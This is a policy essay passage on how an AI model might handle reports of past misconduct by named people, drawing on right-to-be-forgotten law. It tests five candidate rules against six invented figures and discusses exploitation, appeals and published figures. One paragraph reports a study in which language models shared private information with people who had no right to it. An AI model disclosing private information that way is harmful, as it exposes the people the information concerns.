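Mayer-Schönberger (2007), in *Useful Void*, proposed restoring forgetting as the default by giving stored information an expiry date. But whoever stores a file could change the date later, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Should Information Have an Expiration Date?*, so a newspaper could keep a story about a minister for ever. Criminal law has stricter versions of this rule. Under the British government's *Rehabilitation Periods*, a conviction with a prison sentence of a year or less becomes spent 12 months after the sentence ends.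 The wait is four years for sentences of more than one and up to four years, and seven years for most longer ones, but some convictions never become spent. Job applicants can normally keep quiet about spent convictions, but *Guidance on the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974* refers them to a list of exceptions where they may have to declare them, so even this law depends partly on the position a person wants.

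Nobody seems to defend the power rule in its pure form. The closest is a test European regulators adopted in 2014, which asks whether finding a page through a name search would protect the public "against improper public or professional conduct", as quoted in LSE Media Policy Project's *Implementing the “right to be forgotten”*. Lexgo's *Europe's right to be forgotten* points out that the test covers more people than the regulators' own examples, such as politicians and senior officials. In an expert opinion for Russia's Constitutional Court, ARTICLE 19 (2019) opposed creating a right to be forgotten, but argued that any existing right should be limited to private individuals and that lawfully public information should be presumed to stay public unless it has demonstrably caused serious harm.

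The weighing rule has the most support, including from the CJEU, the regulators and OpenAI. Google set up an advisory council after *Google Spain*, and in February 2015, after seven consultations around Europe, the council recommended four criteria. Floridi (2015), in *Should You Have The Right To Be Forgotten On Google?*, writes as a member of the council and lists them as:

- the person's role in public life;
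- the type of information, and whether it points towards a private or a public interest;
- the source, for example a newspaper;
- the time that has passed, and whether old information is still relevant.

For crimes, the council also considered how severe the offence was and what part the requester played in it. According to ARTICLE 19, it thought that reports of human rights violations should weigh against delisting. One of Google's published decisions fits this advice. Someone asked Google to delist four pages about important historical events in a South American country, including two archived documents from the 1980s, and said that the pages threatened their own and their family's physical and psychological stability. Google refused because the events were historical and the person had been involved in them.

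The question rule is closest to contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. *Say Something Else* (2026) summarises privacy in this theory as information moving in ways that suit the setting, rather than as secrecy. The setting depends on who is involved, what kind of information it is and on what terms they pass it on. A detail that is fine to tell a close friend may be unnecessary to share when renting a flat. Delisting is a crude version of this, because a search engine checks for a name and has little other information about the setting.

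### Six invented cases

The following people and events are all invented:

- Henrik Solvane is a sitting transport minister. In January 2012 a court sentenced him to 18 months in prison for taking bribes as a harbour official. The conviction is now spent.
- Marta Quill, a former mayor, teaches geography. In 2016 a court acquitted her of steering contracts to a friend.
- Dov Perrin ran an investment company. In 2013 a financial regulator found that he had misled investors, fined him and banned him from the industry for five years. He now sells financial advice again.
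- Lena Orsk is a member of parliament. At 16 she received a police caution for shoplifting, which a local newspaper reported during her first campaign.
- Tomas Vey is a film star. In 2019 five people told newspapers that he had sexually assaulted them. He denies it, and prosecutors never charged him.
- Ines Calder resigned from a town council in 2011 after auditors found false expenses claims. She repaid the money, has held no public role since and drives a bus.

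Suppose the fixed-time rule uses the British periods for convictions and cautions, treats an acquittal as spent at once, and allows ten years for everything else. The ten-year figure is arbitrary, as any such figure would be. Solvane's sentence ended in July 2013, so his conviction became spent in July 2017.

The table shows what the assistant would do when a user asks about each person by name. Wherever it mentions a charge or accusation, it also gives the outcome.

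| Person | Full record | Fixed time | Power | Weighing | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvane, minister, spent bribery conviction | Mention | Leave out since 2017 | Mention | Mention | Mention if the user asks about him as a politician |
| Quill, acquitted ex-mayor, now a teacher | Mention | Leave out | Leave out | Probably leave out | Mention only if the user asks about her time as mayor |
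| Perrin, sanctioned, selling advice again | Mention | Leave out since 2023 | Mention | Mention | Mention if the user may become a client |
| Orsk, MP, cautioned at 16 | Mention | Leave out | Mention | Leave out | Leave out unless the user asks about the caution |
| Vey, actor, accused and never charged | Mention | Mention until 2029 | Mention if stardom counts as power | Reviewers could differ | Mention if the user asks how he treats people, not about his films |
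| Calder, councillor who left public life | Mention | Leave out since 2021 | Leave out | Probably leave out | Mention only if the user asks about her time on the council |

### Where the rules agree and disagree

For four of these people, one rule gives a different answer from the other four. The fixed-time rule is the only one that would hide the records of Solvane and Perrin from voters and clients, and the full-record rule is the only one that would show Quill's trial and Calder's expenses to anyone who looked them up. What the person does now matters most in all four cases, but neither rule depends on it, since the fixed-time rule uses only the date and the full-record rule only whether the information is true.

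The law spares Solvane from having to disclose his spent conviction, but it does not require everyone else to act as if there had been no trial. The English court that decided NT1's claim against Google treated a spent conviction as one consideration among several. This answers a possible defence of the fixed-time rule, that the state has declared the conviction spent and an assistant should not overrule it.

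The power rule gets only Orsk's case wrong. Because she holds power, the assistant would mention her teenage shoplifting to every constituent who looked her up, although British law treats a youth caution as spent immediately. The rule fails because it considers her position but not what she did. The regulators' 2014 test suggests a fix, which is to mention a wrong only if knowing about it would protect people from misconduct in the position the person now holds or seeks. With this change, the power rule gives the same answers as weighing for everyone except possibly Vey. But somebody would then have to judge relevance, and an opponent could argue that theft at any age shows dishonesty. That argument would be much stronger if Orsk had been 30 when she stole, or if she had lied about the caution during the campaign.

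The disagreement about Vey is over evidence. No court cleared him, so the reports about him are not out of date in the way that reports of Quill's charge are, but no official body has found that he did anything wrong either. The fixed-time rule would remove the accusations in 2029, even if a sixth person came forward in 2028 and made the earlier accounts more important. Reviewers who weighed the facts could reasonably disagree about how much five separate accounts should matter without a charge. The question rule seems best here. A young actor deciding whether to work with him should learn that five people have accused him, that he denies it and that prosecutors never charged him. Someone asking which films he made in the 1990s does not need to know this.

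The question rule would do equally well in the other cases if the assistant could tell what each user wanted, but often it can't. "Who is Dov Perrin?" could come from a pensioner with savings to invest or from a neighbour who has just met him at a party. Even with more context, models judge badly who should learn what. In Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, one language model played someone with private information and another played someone who wanted it. The models shared the information with people who needed it and had a right to it, but also with people who had no right to it. These simulated conversations were about private matters, so they are only indirect evidence about public records. People also disagree about what counts as a privacy violation, as *Say Something Else* notes, so there may be no agreed answer for a model to learn.

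An assistant that follows the question rule therefore needs a default for short, ambiguous questions, and the repaired power rule is a good one. With that default, the assistant would mention Perrin's ban to anyone who asked who he was, because he now sells advice. It would mention Calder's expenses only if the user's question made them relevant.

### How powerful people could exploit each rule

The full-record rule is the hardest to exploit through removal requests because it doesn't allow them. It doesn't stop other methods, such as false copyright claims and floods of flattering articles. It also helps people hurt their opponents. A rival who found Orsk's caution could get it into a newspaper a week before the vote, and every assistant would then repeat it.

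Under a fixed-time rule, a guilty person with influence only has to wait for the information to be forgotten. Russia's right to be forgotten, which became law in 2015, lets people ask search companies to remove links to information that has lost its significance, but excludes crimes that prosecutors can still pursue. The Moscow Times' *Right to Be Forgotten Exposes Russia to Risks* (2015) pointed out that the time limit for prosecution in Russia runs from two to 15 years, so someone accused of fraud but not convicted within two years could ask for this. An official who can slow down an investigation can therefore escape trial and then ask for links to the accusation to be removed. According to Madhyamam's *Russia's parliament gives citizens right to be forgotten*, the head of the parliamentary committee on information policy said that legislators had dropped wording that risked covering any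 authentic information more than three years old.

A less obvious weakness of the British periods is that they depend on the sentence. This favors people who can afford good lawyers, which is easier for a minister than for a shopkeeper. A defendant whose lawyers get him 12 months in prison instead of 18 waits one year after the sentence ends instead of four.

An official can get around the power rule by leaving office for a while. Under the Russian law, civil servants could request the removal of links about their work only after proving that they had left the service, according to Global Voices' *President Putin Signs Russian ‘Right to Be Forgotten’ Into Law* (2015). Unless the links are restored when the official returns, someone could resign, have the links removed, and take office again a year later without them in the search results. In the European Union, a search company could refuse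 such a request because of the public interest, but the Russian law has no comparable general exception, according to Nurullaev's *Right to Be Forgotten in the European Union and Russia* (2015). A developer that uses the power rule should make every removal end when the person takes up or seeks power again, and should require the person to report that.

People exploit the weighing rule mainly through the evidence they submit, as the businessman with the forged acquittal did. Rich requesters can also try again with a better lawyer.

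Under the question rule, lawyers cannot apply to have information removed. But a developer under pressure from a government or an advertiser could quietly narrow its view of when misconduct is relevant. There would be no formal request, decision or notice, so outsiders could detect the change only by repeatedly asking the assistant the same questions.

### Cost, and who should decide

The full-record rule takes almost no work to apply. The fixed-time rule is harder than it looks, because the time before a British conviction becomes spent depends on the sentence, the offender's age and any later offences. In an example from the government's guidance, Sandra's theft conviction would have become spent in September 2016, but she committed battery before then, and the second conviction kept both unspent until May 2017. To apply the periods correctly, a developer would need people's full criminal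 records, which data protection law gives it very little right to collect.

The power rule requires keeping up with people's careers, and the weighing rule requires reviewers to decide individual claims. Belli wonders whether deciding each claim separately is the best way to handle a potentially enormous number of them, and whether different courts would decide consistently. The question rule needs no reviewers for individual requests, but the assistant has to make a judgment in every answer, and a mistake in its judgment would repeat across millions of conversations.

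A legislature can write the full-record or fixed-time rule once and leave little for anyone else to decide. The power and weighing rules need a decision-maker, and companies are not obviously good at the job. The European regulators' joint check on erasure requests, EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), found several problems with how organisations refuse them:

- Some treated the exceptions in Article 17 as automatic and did not consider the individual case.
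- Some reported extremely high refusal rates.
- In several cases online newspapers and similar outlets cited freedom of expression without any record of having weighed it against the person's interests.
- Some could not provide the number of requests they had refused.

An AI developer with the same habits would refuse Calder as automatically as Solvane. Pressure can also push companies to grant requests too readily. The Russian law gives search companies ten days to review a request. They can face fines for wrongly refusing one but no penalty for wrongly granting one.

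ARTICLE 19 argues that search companies cannot judge relevance, since a fact that no longer matters to the person it concerns may matter a great deal to the person searching. It thinks people should usually apply directly to a court. A court hears both sides and gives reasons, but few private people could afford a case, as the Australian mayor Brian Hood found when he considered suing OpenAI. Regulators cost the requester less and have long experience. The register of cases they handled jointly includes more than 500 final decisions on erasure. Regulators are less suitable when the requester is a minister, whose government may control the regulator's budget.

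It seems sensible to let the developer decide requests from private people, with a regulator to hear complaints. If a current official or candidate wants a true report of misconduct hidden, the developer could refuse and leave the person to persuade a court. The burden on courts would be small, since officials and politicians accounted for fewer than 4 percent of URLs in the study of Google's decisions from 2016 to 2019, and many of those had nothing to do with misconduct. Someone like Solvane can also afford a lawyer. The arrangement would be hard on Orsk, so developers should be free to leave out trivial or juvenile matters without a court order.

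### Notice to publishers

Whoever decides whether to hide a report, the person who wants it hidden usually takes part in the process, while readers who would want to see it don't. Notifying the publisher gives it a reason to argue for those readers. The advisory council recommended telling publishers about delisting requests and giving them a way to challenge improper ones. Floridi wanted to involve publishers throughout the process.

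Google told the SOVA Center, a Russian organisation, that someone had asked it to delist two of the centre's pages, which mentioned a person's convictions for hate crimes. ARTICLE 19 thought that this person had probably made the request. Google's notice, which the law did not require, allowed the centre to challenge the law before the Constitutional Court. ARTICLE 19's opinion in the case also pointed out a gap that matters for ministers like Solvane. The exception for convictions ends once the record is expunged, even if the public still has a clear interest in it.

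European regulators have been more cautious. In 2014 they said that search companies have no general duty to inform website operators, though contacting one may be legitimate to understand a case better, according to Mondaq's *EU Art 29 releases guidelines on the right to be forgotten*. A publisher that learns of a request may print the story again, as Techdirt did. Floridi would discourage misuse, but he thinks the possibility of it is no argument against a publisher's right to know and to appeal. His view is convincing when an official makes the request. But for someone like Calder, a new article about her attempt to be forgotten could do more harm than the old one, and a developer could reasonably ask the newspaper about the facts without revealing who had complained.

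Notifying publishers is harder for AI developers than for search companies. A search company removes a page that has one publisher, but a model may have learned the same fact from forty newspapers. A developer could notify the publishers of the pages that its assistant cites. OpenAI could already do this, since it advises requesters to include the web addresses that appear in the chats they complain about.

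### Appeals

Current appeal routes mostly serve the person making the request. OpenAI tells people whose requests it declines that they can complain to their regulator, but it describes no similar route for a newspaper or reader who thinks it wrongly granted a request. Google does let website owners ask for a second review.

A right of appeal for publishers would help only to a limited extent. Editors have little reason to spend time defending a fifteen-year-old story that brings in no readers, and some newspapers that reported old scandals no longer exist. Appeals also favour requesters with money and patience. When a removal would benefit an official, a developer could have a second reviewer check the decision, so that the public's interest is considered even if no publisher appeals. This would delay some legitimate removals, such as that of a minister's home address, so the second check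 should come after the removal in cases that affect someone's safety.

### Published figures

ARTICLE 19 wants search companies to publish the nature, volume and outcome of the requests they receive, in enough detail for outsiders to hold them to account. AI developers should publish at least as much as Google does. They should also report convictions, official findings, unproven allegations and acquittals separately, whereas Google combines them.

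One objection is that detailed figures can identify people. If a developer reported one removal for a former minister in Luxembourg, journalists might soon work out who it was. The developer could avoid this by combining small countries or several years. Another objection is that figures can't show whether the decisions were right, since a refusal rate of 87 percent might be too high or too low. Anonymised examples help a little, but the developer chooses them. It would be better for a regulator or an outside researcher to read a random sample of the files in confidence, including requests that the developer granted, and publish how often they disagreed with its decisions. This would cost money, and the reviewers would have to see sensitive material about people who had asked for privacy. But wrongful removals rarely lead to complaints, so someone has to look for them.
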